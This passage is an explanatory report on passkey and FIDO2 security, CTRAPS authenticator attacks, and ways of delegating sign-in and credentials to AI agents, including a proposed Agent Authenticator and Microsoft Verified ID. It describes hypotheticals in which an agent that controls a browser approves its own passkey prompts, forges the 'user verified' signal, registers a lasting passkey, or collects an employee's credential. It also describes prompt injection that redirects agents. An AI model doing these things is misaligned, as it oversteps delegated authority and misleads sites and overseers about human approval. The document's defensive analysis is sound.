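Some security keys use near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio in contactless cards. Under CTAP, if such a key has no other way to sense a gesture, placing it on a reader counts as user presence for up to two minutes.

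### Synced and device-bound passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays in the authenticator that created it. With a synced passkey, a phone maker or password manager copies the private key to the user's other devices, so the user can still sign in after losing a phone.

Two more flags show the site which kind of passkey is in use. One shows whether the passkey may be backed up, which never changes, and the other shows whether it is backed up now. In the flags byte, user presence adds 1, user verification adds 4, permission to back up adds 8 and an existing backup adds 16. A fingerprint sign-in with a backed-up passkey therefore gives 29, and a touch on a device-bound key without a PIN gives 1.

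The flags do not show how many copies exist, where they are, or how well the user has protected the cloud account that syncs them. Users can also export some passkeys manually, so another person may have a copy.

Even a device-bound private key can sometimes be extracted. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) describes a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon that Yubico had used in its YubiKey 5 security keys. An attacker with specialised equipment and physical possession of a YubiKey could recover private keys from it.

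### Attestation

When an authenticator registers a passkey, it can provide attestation, which is evidence about the authenticator itself. Usually, a key that the manufacturer installed signs the new public key together with a number that identifies the authenticator's model. The site can look up the model in a directory run by the FIDO Alliance to learn, for example, how well it protects keys. All units of a model normally share the number, so it does not identify the employee's individual device.

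User verification checks the person and can happen at every sign-in. A site needs attestation, which covers the equipment and happens once, to know how far to trust the verification flag. An authenticator can be ordinary software, and the cryptography does not prevent a program from setting every flag to "yes" with nobody present. Good attestation gives the site a reason to believe that the authenticator actually checked the user. Without it, the site has only the authenticator's own report, for the backup flags as well as the verification flag.

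Sites receive attestation only if they request it, and many authenticators do not provide it. For a synced passkey, attestation could describe only the authenticator that created the passkey, which may not be the one now in use.

### What a successful sign-in proves

If the server makes all its checks, a successful sign-in proves that a holder of the private key registered for the account has just signed the site's challenge. If the browser follows the protocol, the request came from a page at the site's own address. If the authenticator follows the protocol, somebody made a gesture, and perhaps passed a PIN or biometric check.

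FIDO2 sign-in does not establish a legal identity. Someone can open a frequent-flyer account in another person's name and register a passkey for it. Later sign-ins will reliably show that the same person has returned, even though that person is an impostor. Connecting the account to a legal identity requires identity proofing, which FIDO2 leaves to the site.

Intent is harder to establish. W3C's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the authenticator detects a touch or a fingerprint. An employee who touches the key out of habit produces the same signature as one who read every word. White (2026), in *Authentication does not equal authorization*, says that a passkey confirms who logged in, "not what they intended". Even the claim that it confirms who logged in is slightly overstated, because people can share an authenticator.

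A sign-in at 9:00 also doesn't approve a ticket purchase at 9:20. Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, notes that a login is meant to check who somebody is at one moment. The airline can ask for the passkey again at checkout and store the new challenge with the order. This is much better evidence of approval, and W3C mentions completing a purchase as something a signature can represent. But most security keys have no screen, so the employee still reads the order on the web page, where malware could display one flight while the airline's server records another.

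### Stolen sessions, weaker methods and rogue passkeys

After sign-in, the site usually gives the browser a cookie so the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. This cookie is normally a bearer token, so malware that copies it can access the account without the passkey.

*CTRAPS* (Casagrande and Antonioli, 2024), a study of attacks on CTAP, lists three earlier session-hijacking attacks on WebAuthn. Researchers had carried out two of them, one with a malicious browser and the other with malware. These demonstrations show that session hijacking works, but they don't measure how common it is. Tying the session to a key on the device, as DPoP does for access tokens, would make a copied session cookie much less useful.

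Many sites also keep a password or a texted code for people who lose their passkeys. An attacker can use a look-alike page to claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and code instead. Because the page doesn't request a passkey, the browser never compares addresses. An attacker who can choose the sign-in method only has to defeat the weakest one the site accepts. Casagrande and Antonioli cite 2021 work by Ulqinaku and colleagues on such downgrade attacks.

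Errors in the site's own software can have a similar effect. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2026-02* (2026) reports a serious flaw in a library that websites use to check WebAuthn responses. On some sites, a person with an account could sign in as another user who had not registered a passkey or security key.

An attacker can also register their own passkey. In one of W3C's sample registrations, the user signs in with a username and password and then creates a passkey. If the site asks for nothing more, anyone who has stolen the password or the session can do the same. Casagrande and Antonioli rate the impact of an earlier rogue-key attack as high and that of session hijacking as medium. That seems right, since a stolen session eventually expires but an added passkey works until somebody removes it, possibly even after the victim changes the password. Sites can reduce the risk by asking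 for an existing passkey before adding another and by notifying the account's owner.

### CTRAPS: attacks on the authenticator

Casagrande and Antonioli mainly study the commands that a computer or phone can send to an authenticator over CTAP. They tried eleven attacks on six hardware authenticators from Yubico, Feitian, SoloKeys and Google, using credentials for ten services, including Microsoft, Apple, GitHub and Facebook. All eleven attacks worked on two of the authenticators, and ten worked on the other four, which lacked the command that the remaining attack abuses.

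The attacks wipe or lock the authenticator, delete or track its passkeys, or make it unusable, but none lets anyone sign in as the victim. They are possible because an authenticator cannot identify the program sending it commands, and a key without a screen cannot show its owner which command it received.

In four of the attacks, the attacker's equipment communicates directly with the authenticator. The factory reset command required user presence but no PIN, and the tested NFC keys treated being near a reader as user presence. An attacker's reader could therefore erase a key without its owner doing anything. The attacks took between 50 and 500 milliseconds, but the reader had to be within about two centimetres of the key, or six and a half with a long-range antenna. An attacker could do this to someone on a crowded train, but attacking many people this way would be slow.

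The other seven attacks swap one command for another on the way to the authenticator. For example, when the employee enters a PIN to sign in, the attacker uses that authorization to list and delete the passkeys on the key. Deletion requires the PIN but no touch. The researchers lost access to their own test accounts at Google and Apple this way.

They simulated this attacker with a program that intercepted USB traffic on the user's computer, which requires administrator rights on Windows. An attacker with that much control could probably steal session cookies too, so the swapping attacks add less danger than the NFC ones. But the swapping attacks still weaken the gesture as evidence of intent, because a PIN or a touch approves whatever command reaches the key, even if the user thinks it is a different command.

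Casagrande and Antonioli reported their findings to the FIDO Alliance in November 2023 and proposed eight changes, including requiring a button press to confirm presence over NFC, a PIN for resets and a touch for deletions. Apple and Microsoft, whose default settings made tracking easier, replied that the report had no security implications for their products.

CTAP 2.3 fixes only part of this. The FIDO Alliance still lets an NFC tap count as presence, though only for keys that cannot sense a gesture another way, and deleting a passkey still requires no touch. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* (2026) describes an optional setting, introduced in version 2.2, that requires a long touch, now five seconds, to reset a key. Yubico presents it as a guard against accidental resets, but it should also stop a hostile NFC reader from wiping a key.

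The researchers also found a bug in Yubico's firmware that revealed nearly all the sites for which a key held passkeys, without requiring a PIN. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-02* (2024) rates the bug as low severity and announces corrected firmware. YubiKeys do not accept firmware updates, so the owner of an affected key has to buy a new one to get the fix.

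## Passkeys when the user is an agent

FIDO2 assumes that a person makes the gesture at sign-in. An AI agent can still get into the employee's airline account if it operates the employee's passkey, if the employee uses the passkey to approve limited access for the agent, or if the agent has an authenticator with its own keys. The airline learns something different about the buyer in each case.

### The agent operates the person's passkey

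An agent may not need to use the passkey. In *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, Copes explains that agentic browsers such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet run inside a browser profile where the person has already signed in. For example, an employee might sign in to an airline's site with a fingerprint at 9:00, and the agent might buy a ticket in the same session at 9:20. Copes considers it far worse to put a password in the agent's instructions, because the password then ends up in the conversation history and probably in a log file.

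The agent has a problem if the airline asks for the passkey again at checkout. WebAuthn requires a user gesture, which is why *AI Agents Authentication* (Delitz, 2025), a guide from the passkey vendor Corbado, takes the common view that agents "cannot use passkeys directly". Browsers can collect some other kinds of credential without involving the user, but under W3C's rules the same request for a passkey always comes back empty. However, a password manager that ignores these rules and skips the gesture can still produce a valid signature.

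Several password managers already break a closely related rule by setting the "user verified" flag without verifying anyone. passkeys.dev's *Known Issues*, a list for developers last updated on 9 April 2026, covers nine versions of six password managers. Seven of the nine versions set the flag this way even when the site requires verification, including all five browser extensions on the list, from 1Password, Bitwarden, KeePassXC, Okta Personal and Proton Pass. The native apps from 1Password and Okta Personal set the flag correctly. The list includes only known problems, so it doesn't show how common the fault is among password managers in general.

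Suppose the employee keeps the airline passkey in one of these extensions, and the agent controls the browser. At checkout, the airline requests the passkey and requires user verification. The extension may display a button that an agent controlling the whole screen may be able to press. The extension then signs with the presence and verification flags both set, so the "user verified" flag no longer means that a person was there.

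The airline can't tell this from the response. The flags byte is 29, the same as for a fingerprint sign-in with a backed-up passkey, and the challenge, origin and signature are all correct. Google's site for web developers, web.dev, advises that if the signature is valid, the server "can consider the flags genuine". A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the flags since the authenticator signed them, but they can still be false.

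Attestation is of limited help. Under W3C's standard, the browser removes the attestation statement in most cases if the site didn't request it at registration, but the number identifying the authenticator's model can remain. The airline could look up that number and distrust the flags from products on the list. Without a signature from the manufacturer, however, a program can report any model number. The airline could instead require attested hardware known to check its users, but it would then turn away many customers with synced passkeys and have to ask existing customers to register again.

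W3C's *PROPOSED Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) would let the next version of WebAuthn, Level 4, give sites additional "trust signals" about password managers and authenticators. The charter also requires an analysis of how these signals would affect privacy, user freedom and centralisation. W3C expects to finish Level 4 in the last quarter of 2028.

Banks have the same problem, because many use passkeys to approve payments as well as logins. The security vendor Transmit Security advertised a live demonstration for 9 September 2026, titled *How AI Agents Operate Passkeys With No Human in the Loop*. In its announcement, the company warns that banks may no longer be able to tell from a successful authentication whether a human is operating the session. The company has an interest in alarming banks, but the passkeys.dev list independently supports the technical premise.

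Some companies want agents to use passkeys. Frédéric Rivain, chief technology officer of the password manager Dashlane, described work on "secure passkey use by agents" in an April announcement by the FIDO Alliance (2026). Dashlane aims to let agents use passkeys without exposing sensitive data by combining browser protections with confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a running program from the rest of the machine.

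Passkeys still protect against look-alike sites when an agent operates them. If a prompt injection sends the agent to air1ine.example, the airline's passkey won't work there, whereas an agent that knew the employee's password could type it in.

At the real airline, though, the agent is impersonating the employee, and the airline can't block the agent without blocking the employee. Nothing limits the agent to one booking. While signed in, it might register another passkey, which would keep working after the trip.

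### The person approves a grant with a passkey

Delitz recommends that people sign in with a passkey themselves and then give the agent a temporary OAuth token with limited scope. For the airline ticket, this could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the employee to an approval page on the airline's site.
2. The employee signs in there with the passkey.
3. The page asks "Allow this agent to book one seat to Denver for up to $400, until Friday?", and the employee presses Allow.
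4. The airline issues the agent a token with those limits, and the agent books the flight.

Here the employee delegates, and the airline can cancel the token without affecting the employee's own access. Where an airline offers this, it is probably the best choice today. Ordinary OAuth permissions may be too coarse to express a $400 limit, but NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows finer ones.

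The employee has to approve the grant somewhere the agent can't reach. If the passkey is in a browser extension that the agent can trigger, the agent could open the approval page, sign in and press Allow itself. A phone that the agent doesn't control would prevent this.

Even when the employee approves in person, the passkey signs the server's random challenge, not the sentence on the page, as Corbado points out in an article on document signing. The signed data includes neither "Denver" nor "$400", and in the steps above the employee presses Allow only after the passkey has signed. If the employee later insists that the page said $200, the airline has only its own records to show otherwise.

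The airline can fix this by deriving the challenge from the grant. It writes the grant in a fixed format, adds a random value so that nobody can reuse an old signature, and has the employee sign the hash of both:

challenge = SHA-256(grant + random value)

If someone changes $400 to $4,000, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. This method works with existing authenticators. The signature doesn't prove what the employee saw, since malware could have changed the amount on the screen.

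W3C may eventually provide a more direct method. The proposed charter for its working group covers signing additional data with keys linked to a passkey but separate from it, and agentic AI is one of the intended uses. The group had not published a first draft of Level 4 when it wrote the charter. The charter also rules out binding requirements for user prompts, so an approval to spend $400 could look different in every browser.

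### Approval fatigue

If the agent has to ask about every seat, bag and fare change, the employee may stop reading the requests. NIST compares this to MFA bombing, in which an attacker floods someone with sign-in notifications until they approve one. With agents, this happens without an attacker, because people who are asked too often learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST warns that approvals given out of habit undermine the accountability and non-repudiation they were supposed to provide.

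NIST bases its argument on this analogy, not on measurements of how people respond to agents. The analogy seems sound, but it doesn't establish how many requests are too many. Using a passkey for each approval probably doesn't solve the problem, since touching a fingerprint reader can become as automatic as clicking a button.

NIST mentions one remedy, a "flight plan", which is a set of actions that the person approves in advance. The employee might approve a trip to Denver with a total budget of $1,200. The employee is more likely to read a single request carefully, but a misled agent could spend the whole $1,200 without asking again. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent search freely and require fresh approval only for actions that cost money or are hard to undo.

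Several companies are working on stronger evidence that a person approved an agent's action. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes the Human Approval and Presence Specification, a proposal from the biometrics company iProov. It links a machine-readable description of the action to a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved it. According to Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents, and another company, Proof, is developing signed authorization. Version 5.8 of the YubiKey includes "hardware-backed authorization" for agent workflows, according to a headline on the FIDO Alliance's website.

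Tying the approval to a specific action is better than signing a random challenge. Under iProov's proposal, the airline would rely on the provider's checks instead of a password manager's flag, which is better only if those checks are good.

### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed an equivalent of a passkey for agents, called the Agent Authenticator. The paper presents a design and an informal security analysis, but Ganesan has not built a full implementation. It is mainly about coding agents, but the same rules can apply to a ticket purchase.

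The design treats the agent and every program it starts as untrusted. A separate program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator runs in the background with separate privileges, holds the keys and decides whether to sign. The employee has an ordinary passkey for approvals.

The runtime supplies the origin, as the browser does for a passkey, and reads it from the live encrypted connection. The model can request a flight booking, but it can't control which site the signature names. If a prompt injection sends the agent to air1ine.example, the runtime passes that address to the authenticator, which has no key for it.

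The authenticator creates a different key pair for each agent at each site, so the airline can revoke one agent's key without disabling the employee's passkey or any other agent. It keeps the private keys in secure hardware, which doesn't export them. A key on a laptop lasts until the employee's permission expires or someone revokes it, while a key in the cloud lasts for one task. If the work moves from the laptop to a cloud server, the agent there gets a new key.

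#### The mandate

A key is unusable until a person has signed a mandate, which sets out what the agent may do with it. For the trip, a mandate might contain:

```
Agent key:            [hash of the public key]
Authenticator:        [its identity], level AL2 or higher
Sites:                airline.example
Actions:              search flights; book one seat, up to $400
Needs fresh approval: book
May delegate further: no
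Expires:              11 December 2026, 18:00
```

The authenticator shows the employee a plain-language version of the mandate, on the laptop or a phone. The employee signs it with the passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. The airline then stores the agent's public key with the employee's account, as a credential it can revoke separately.

Ganesan allows a mandate to name several sites, but this may be awkward in practice because an ordinary passkey signs for only one site. A hotel would normally reject a signature the employee made for the airline. A mandate covering both seems to need either a signature for each or an identity provider (a service that vouches for users' logins) that both trust.

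#### Buying the ticket

When the agent decides to book, the purchase takes these steps:

1. The runtime connects to the airline, which sends a fresh challenge.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows this site and action, that it hasn't expired, and that the required level of key protection is still in place.
3. Because booking needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the booking to the employee's phone.
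4. The employee approves with the passkey, which signs a hash of the data for this one booking.
5. The authenticator signs the data with the agent's key and attaches the employee's signature.
6. The airline checks everything and issues a short-lived access token, tied to the agent's key with DPoP.

The signed data contains the site and origin, the challenge, the credential's identifier, the hash of the mandate, the protection level, a counter, the action and two flags. The flags replace user presence and user verification. The `mb` flag means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the `ha` flag means that a human approved this specific action. A search would set only `mb`, so the agent can look for flights overnight without the employee's approval for each search.

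These flags are better evidence than the ones in a passkey sign-in, because the airline can check them. It has the mandate, so it can compare the requested action with the permitted ones. When `ha` is set, it also has the employee's signature on that booking.

The `ha` flag is still only as reliable as the employee's passkey. If a browser extension holds the passkey and the agent can trigger the extension, the agent could approve its own booking. Ganesan recommends device-bound passkeys for approvers and lets them approve on a device other than the agent's, which should prevent this if people follow the advice.

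The counter could also cause trouble, because the airline must revoke the agent's key if the counter fails to increase. As with passkeys, this can happen when requests arrive out of order as well as when a key has been copied, so an honest agent that sends ten searches at once could easily lose its key.

#### Assurance levels

The authenticator gives the airline a simple rating of how well the hardware and software protect the agent's key:

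| Level | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software only | A key in an ordinary file |
| AL1 | The system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud provider's identity for the software | A cloud program with no hardware-held key |
| AL2 | Secure hardware for the key, but no isolation for the software on the machine | A laptop with a security chip |
| AL3 | A protected environment that isolates both the key and the agent's code, with a check on the runtime | A cloud server with confidential computing |

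The rating comes from attestation, but the airline doesn't need to understand each manufacturer's format. It can set a rule such as "bookings need AL2 and human approval". The levels measure how well the system protects the key and the running code, not how well the agent makes decisions, so an agent at AL3 can still be misled by a false claim on a hotel's website.

#### Records and existing services

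The authenticator records every action it signs or refuses, along with the agent, the mandate, the target and the outcome. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so deleting or changing an old record breaks the chain. The airline receives the latest hash with each request and can later use it as independent evidence. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but this would leave a visible gap in the records.

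Few services would adopt a new sign-in system just for this, so Ganesan describes how to connect the authenticator to OAuth, MCP and other existing systems. If an airline accepts only a traditional token, the authenticator can obtain one and keep it away from the model. It then records the action at AL1 or lower, since the token lacks the protections of the full design.

#### Limits of the design

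Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, usability or deployment, and lists a working version for Linux, macOS and one cloud environment as the next step. The security argument is informal, and Ganesan plans to check it with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. Ganesan rates the design against five real incidents and expects it to block or contain all of them, but these ratings are the author's own judgments, not test results.

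The laptop is probably the weakest technical point. Hardware can stop malware from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator tries to sign only for programs it launched, but it relies on a software check that someone with administrator rights can defeat. The threat model excludes such attackers. For high-risk actions, the employee's approval on a separate phone offers some protection.

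Ganesan acknowledges that approval fatigue remains a problem and calls for user studies. Hardware attestation could also let sites recognise an employee's machine and link the employee's activity across them. Sending only the assurance level reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The levels are only as trustworthy as the hardware and cloud companies behind them.

If a prompt injection causes the agent to book the wrong flight at the real airline, the site, key and mandate may all be correct. The mandate limits the loss to one seat at $400, and the employee can notice the mistake in the summary on their phone. If the employee reads that summary, this is much better than an open session in the employee's name.

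### The FIDO Alliance's work on agents

The FIDO Alliance announced an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group on 28 April 2026. At launch, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Mobile ID World's *OpenAI Joins FIDO Alliance to Shape How Phones Authenticate AI Agents* reports that OpenAI had recently joined the Alliance. A Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, is developing standards for purchases based on two existing proposals, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Supporters of the Alliance's work include PayPal, American Express and the password managers 1Password, Dashlane and LastPass.

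The work covers three areas:

- **Verifiable user instructions** would let people authorize an agent's actions by a phishing-resistant method, without giving it their credentials.
- **Agent authentication** would let a service check that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits.
- **Trusted delegation for commerce** would let agents make purchases within limits that the user controls.

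Work on user instructions could improve the airline's approval page, where the passkey doesn't yet sign the grant. The plans for agent authentication are less clear. The April announcement emphasises telling legitimate agents from unauthorized ones, which suggests that agents will have their own credentials. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes this area as letting agents sign in for users without holding "raw user credentials", which could also cover a service that operates the employee's passkey for the agent. But the group intends to set clear boundaries between what users and agents initiate, so a design that hides the agent from the airline would fit poorly.

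The group is working on technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and best practices, but no public draft of an agent authentication standard seems to exist as of 5 December 2026. In September, Shikiar still described the main tasks as "work ahead" in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a link to a real person who can withdraw that authority.

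Shikiar also argues that certification must show whether products follow the standards. The password managers that report a verified user without checking anyone show why. A new flag for "agent" or "human" would be of little use if software could also set it without checking.

### FIDO Device Onboard

The FIDO Alliance already has a standard for equipment without a user, FIDO Device Onboard, which it first published in 2021. The standard sets up devices such as industrial sensors and network gateways when they arrive at their new owner's site.

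The manufacturer puts a key in the device and creates an ownership voucher, a signed digital document. Each time the device is sold, the seller signs the voucher over to the buyer's public key. When someone first switches the device on, it contacts a server that gives it the address of its owner's management service. The device proves its identity with its factory key, and the service proves ownership with the voucher and its own private key, so nobody has to make a gesture or type a password. The service then installs the settings and credentials the device needs.

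FIDO Device Onboard suits a sensor better than a travel agent. The sensor is a single physical object with a factory key, whereas a provider can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. The voucher also transfers ownership of the whole device, but the employee only wants to let the agent buy one ticket. FIDO Device Onboard doesn't handle sign-in to outside services such as the airline's, but it could help an agency set up the computers that run its agents, including the secure hardware that would hold an Agent Authenticator's keys.

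## A claim vouched for by a third party: Microsoft Entra Verified ID

A passkey can show the airline that a customer has come back, but it can't show that the customer works for the US government and may buy a government fare. The employing agency has the records to confirm that. Microsoft Entra Verified ID lets the agency sign a statement about the employee, who can then show it to any airline that trusts the agency. The airline doesn't need a connection to the agency's login system.

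### Verifiable credentials and decentralized identifiers

A signed statement of this kind is called a verifiable credential, and W3C maintains the standard for it. The issuer, here the agency, signs one or more claims about a subject, the employee. The holder keeps the credential in a wallet, which is software that stores credentials and keys. The holder then presents the credential to a verifier, the airline. The holder is usually the subject, but a parent might hold a child's vaccination record.

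Verifiers need to find the right public key from an issuer's or holder's name. W3C's *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (2021) meets this need with the decentralized identifier (DID), a text string that leads to a document containing the key. A DID can refer to a person, an organisation, a thing or an abstract entity, so an AI agent can have one. Whoever controls a DID can prove that control with the private key, without anyone's permission.

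There are many kinds of DID, each with its own way of finding the document. For issuers and verifiers, Verified ID uses did:web, which relies on ordinary web addresses. The agency's identifier might be did:web:agency.example. According to Microsoft's *Register your decentralized ID for did:web*, the agency uploads the document to a fixed location on its own website, and wallets and verifiers fetch the public keys from there.

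Microsoft's description of DIDs as independent of any external organisation is hard to reconcile with did:web. The identifier stops working if the agency loses its domain name, and someone who takes over the web server could replace the public key and sign credentials in the agency's name. Verified ID used to offer an alternative, ION, which records identifiers through the Bitcoin blockchain, but Microsoft supported it only as a preview and dropped it in December 2023.

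### What Verified ID supports

The table combines the standards that Microsoft listed in May 2026 with the wallets and the optional face check it describes elsewhere.

| Part | What Verified ID uses |
|---|---|
| Identifier for issuers and verifiers | did:web |
| Data model | W3C's Verifiable Credentials Data Model 1.1 |
| Credential format | JSON Web Token (JWT), a compact signed text |
| Wallet | Microsoft Authenticator, or a phone app built with Microsoft's Wallet Library |
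| Issuance | OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance |
| Presentation | OpenID's presentation protocol, with Presentation Exchange 2.0.0 for describing what the verifier wants |
| Domain linking | Well Known DID Configuration |
| Revocation check | Verifiable Credential Status List |
| Check of the person | Face Check |

Verified ID's data model is one version behind the W3C standard. W3C made version 2.0 a standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. New credentials use an elliptic curve allowed by FIPS 186-5, the digital signature standard that federal agencies must follow.

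Domain linking lets users check whose DID they are dealing with. The agency names its website in its DID document and puts a file signed with the DID's key on that website. An impostor who controls only the website or only the DID can't complete the link. According to Microsoft's *Verify domain ownership to your decentralized identifier*, Authenticator displays a "Verified" icon if the link is valid and a full-page warning if it isn't.

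The icon means only that one party controls both the DID and the domain. Microsoft tells developers that the easiest way to get a domain is to open an Azure storage account, which comes with a web address. A fraudster could do that too, so the employee still has to recognise the address.

With Face Check, the employee takes a live selfie, and Microsoft's cloud service compares it with a photo in the credential. The verifier sets a minimum confidence score between 50 and 100. If the selfie scores lower, the whole presentation fails. Otherwise the verifier receives the score but not the selfie. The default minimum is 70, although Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID and unlocking high assurance verifications* describes 80 to 90 as suitable for most security applications. It gives no error rates for either setting. Patel (2024), in *Face Check is now generally available*, gives a price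 of $0.25 per check and says the feature can detect deepfakes, but includes no test results.

### Issuing the government fare credential

The employee signs in to the agency's website and asks for the credential. The agency's server sends Verified ID a request with the credential type, the claims and an expiry date. Verified ID returns a link, which the website displays as a QR code. The employee scans it with Authenticator and enters a PIN. Verified ID then signs the credential with the agency's key, naming the employee's DID as the subject, and Authenticator stores it.

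Without its signature, the decoded credential could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "did:web:agency.example",
  "sub": "did:[the employee's identifier]",
  "nbf": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1798761600,
  "vc": {
    "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "FederalEmployee"],
    "credentialSubject": {
      "name": "[the employee's name]",
      "governmentFare": "eligible"
    },
    "credentialStatus": { [where to check for revocation] }
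  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer's DID, which leads to the agency's public key |
| `sub` | The subject's DID, which identifies the key that the employee's wallet must use |
| `nbf`, `exp` | The credential is valid from 5 December 2026 to the start of 2027 |
| `type` | A label that the agency chose for this kind of credential |
| `credentialSubject` | The claims themselves |
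| `credentialStatus` | Tells the verifier how to find out whether the agency has withdrawn the credential |

The name lets the airline compare the credential with the ticket. Without it, the employee could use the entitlement to buy a cheap seat for a friend. The agency should add little else, because the signature covers the whole text and the wallet can't remove a claim without invalidating the signature. An airline checking the fare entitlement would also receive the employee's pay grade if the agency had included it. W3C's data model allows cryptographic methods that reveal only selected claims, but a plain JWT doesn't support them.

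Microsoft's *Request Service REST API issuance specification* gives four sources for the claims in a credential. The issuer can take them from a login, supply them from its own application, copy them from another credential that the user presents, or let the user state them. The issuer signs the credential in every case.

### Presenting it to the airline

When the employee chooses a government fare, the airline checks the credential in five steps:

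1. The airline's server asks Verified ID for a `FederalEmployee` credential from did:web:agency.example in which `governmentFare` is "eligible".
2. The airline's website displays a QR code, and the employee scans it.
3. Authenticator displays the airline's name and asks for approval.
4. If the employee approves, Authenticator signs a presentation, which contains the credential, with the employee's private key.
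5. Verified ID checks the signatures and the revocation status, and sends the result to the airline's server.

The airline learns the claims, the issuer's DID and domain, the dates, whether the credential is still valid, and the employee's own DID. Some years ago, Microsoft changed Authenticator to use the same DID with every issuer and verifier instead of a different one for each. An airline and a hotel could therefore compare DIDs and learn that they share a customer, which they can't do with passkeys.

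Microsoft's *Request Service REST API presentation specification* makes the list of accepted issuers in a request optional. If the airline leaves it out, Verified ID accepts the requested credential type from any issuer. The type is only a label, and anyone with a Microsoft Entra subscription, even a free one, can issue credentials, so a fraudster could create a `FederalEmployee` credential that passes the signature and revocation checks. The airline would catch this only if its own software compared the issuer's DID with the agency's. Domain checking is also off by default, but turning it on wouldn't stop a fraudster who has properly linked a domain.

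The airline therefore needs to know the agency's DID and credential type in advance, as Microsoft acknowledges. Microsoft runs a directory, the Verified ID Network, where issuers can publish their credential types and verifiers can search for them. The airline can use a listing to find a credential, but it still has to decide which issuers to trust. It also has to trust the agency to check its employees, keep its records current, and protect its signing key and website. If the airline uses Microsoft's service to verify the presentation, it has to trust that service too.

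### What a presentation proves

The OpenID Foundation (2025) defines cryptographic holder binding as the ability to prove legitimate possession of a credential by controlling the same private key at issuance and presentation. A successful presentation to the airline therefore proves that the agency's key signed the claims and that the presenter controls the key the agency tied to them. Someone who copies only the credential's text can't use it because they don't control that second key.

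The presentation doesn't prove that the employee is the person holding the phone. A colleague could use the phone while it is unlocked, and the employee's key may not be confined to one phone, because Authenticator keeps an encrypted backup of the secret from which it derives the key. Face Check reduces the risk that someone else is presenting the credential. The presentation also doesn't show that the employee agreed to a particular flight or price, because the airline asked only about the entitlement.

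W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims". If a clerk at the agency ticks the wrong box, the agency signs a false claim and every check succeeds. The employee might also resign on Friday with a credential that stays valid until January unless someone at the agency remembers to revoke it. Conversely, an employee could make their own credential containing a true claim, and the airline should reject it because the agency didn't sign it.

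If the agency used self-attested claims, it would be vouching for whatever fare status employees typed in. The verification result that Microsoft describes has no field for the source of a claim, so the airline can't tell whether the status came from the employee or from a personnel record. The airline has to ask the agency how it establishes eligibility before deciding whether to accept the credential.

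### Can an agent use the employee's credential?

The underlying standards are compatible with AI agents. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations* (2024) allows a wallet to be local software or a remote service, run by the holder or someone else, so the protocol does not require a phone or a human holder.

Verified ID is narrower in practice. Microsoft defines the user as a "person or entity" but describes Authenticator as a wallet for "real people". Its Wallet Library is for Android and iOS apps, and Face Check works only with Authenticator. Microsoft documents no Verified ID wallet for AI agents, so the travel agent has no supported way to hold the credential.

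#### The agent asks and the employee presents

The agent can still get the government fare if the employee presents the credential. The agent opens the airline's booking page and forwards the QR code to the employee, who scans it and approves the request in Authenticator. The airline then applies the fare in the browser session that the agent controls. This should work with existing products. The airline learns that the employee is entitled to the fare, but not that software is buying the ticket.

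An attacker can use the same method. The attacker starts a booking at the real airline, copies the QR code to a fake travel page, and persuades the employee to scan it. Authenticator displays the real airline's name and verified domain because the request came from the airline, but the fare goes to the attacker's session. A passkey wouldn't work on the fake page, but nothing in the request Microsoft describes ties a QR code to the page displaying it. The name in the credential limits the damage if the airline compares it with the name on the ticket.

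#### The agent holds the key

Someone could instead build a wallet for the agent and put the employee's credential and key in it. The agent could then impersonate the employee to any verifier at any time. The agency's own rules determine whether this is allowed.

This could happen by accident when the agency issues the credential. Microsoft tells issuers in its issuance specification to send the PIN through a separate channel, but its tutorial displays the PIN on the browser page. An agent that controls the employee's browser could read the QR code and the PIN. With compatible wallet software, it might be able to collect the credential itself. The agency would then have signed a statement that the agent's DID belongs to a federal employee. Sending the PIN to the employee's phone would make this much harder.

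A verifier that requires Face Check can prevent an agent from presenting the credential without the employee. But the employee can still take the selfie and then leave the rest of the purchase to the agent.

#### The agent has its own credential

It would be better for the agency to issue a separate credential to the agent's DID, with a claim such as "may request government fares for this employee". This would be delegation, and the agency could revoke the agent's credential separately. Verified ID lets issuers define their own credential types, so the claim is easy to write. The agent would still need a wallet, and the airline and the agency would have to agree on what the claim means. Spending limits would require more detailed rules.

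### Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's main identity product for agents is Entra Agent ID, which works differently from Verified ID. It gives an agent an identity in an organisation's Entra directory, which already holds the accounts of the organisation's employees and applications. Microsoft made it generally available in 2026.

An administrator begins with a blueprint, a template for a kind of agent. The agency could use a "travel assistant" blueprint to create many agent identities, each with its own entry in the directory. Every identity can have a sponsor, a person responsible for the agent. If the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, an automated workflow can transfer the role to someone else.

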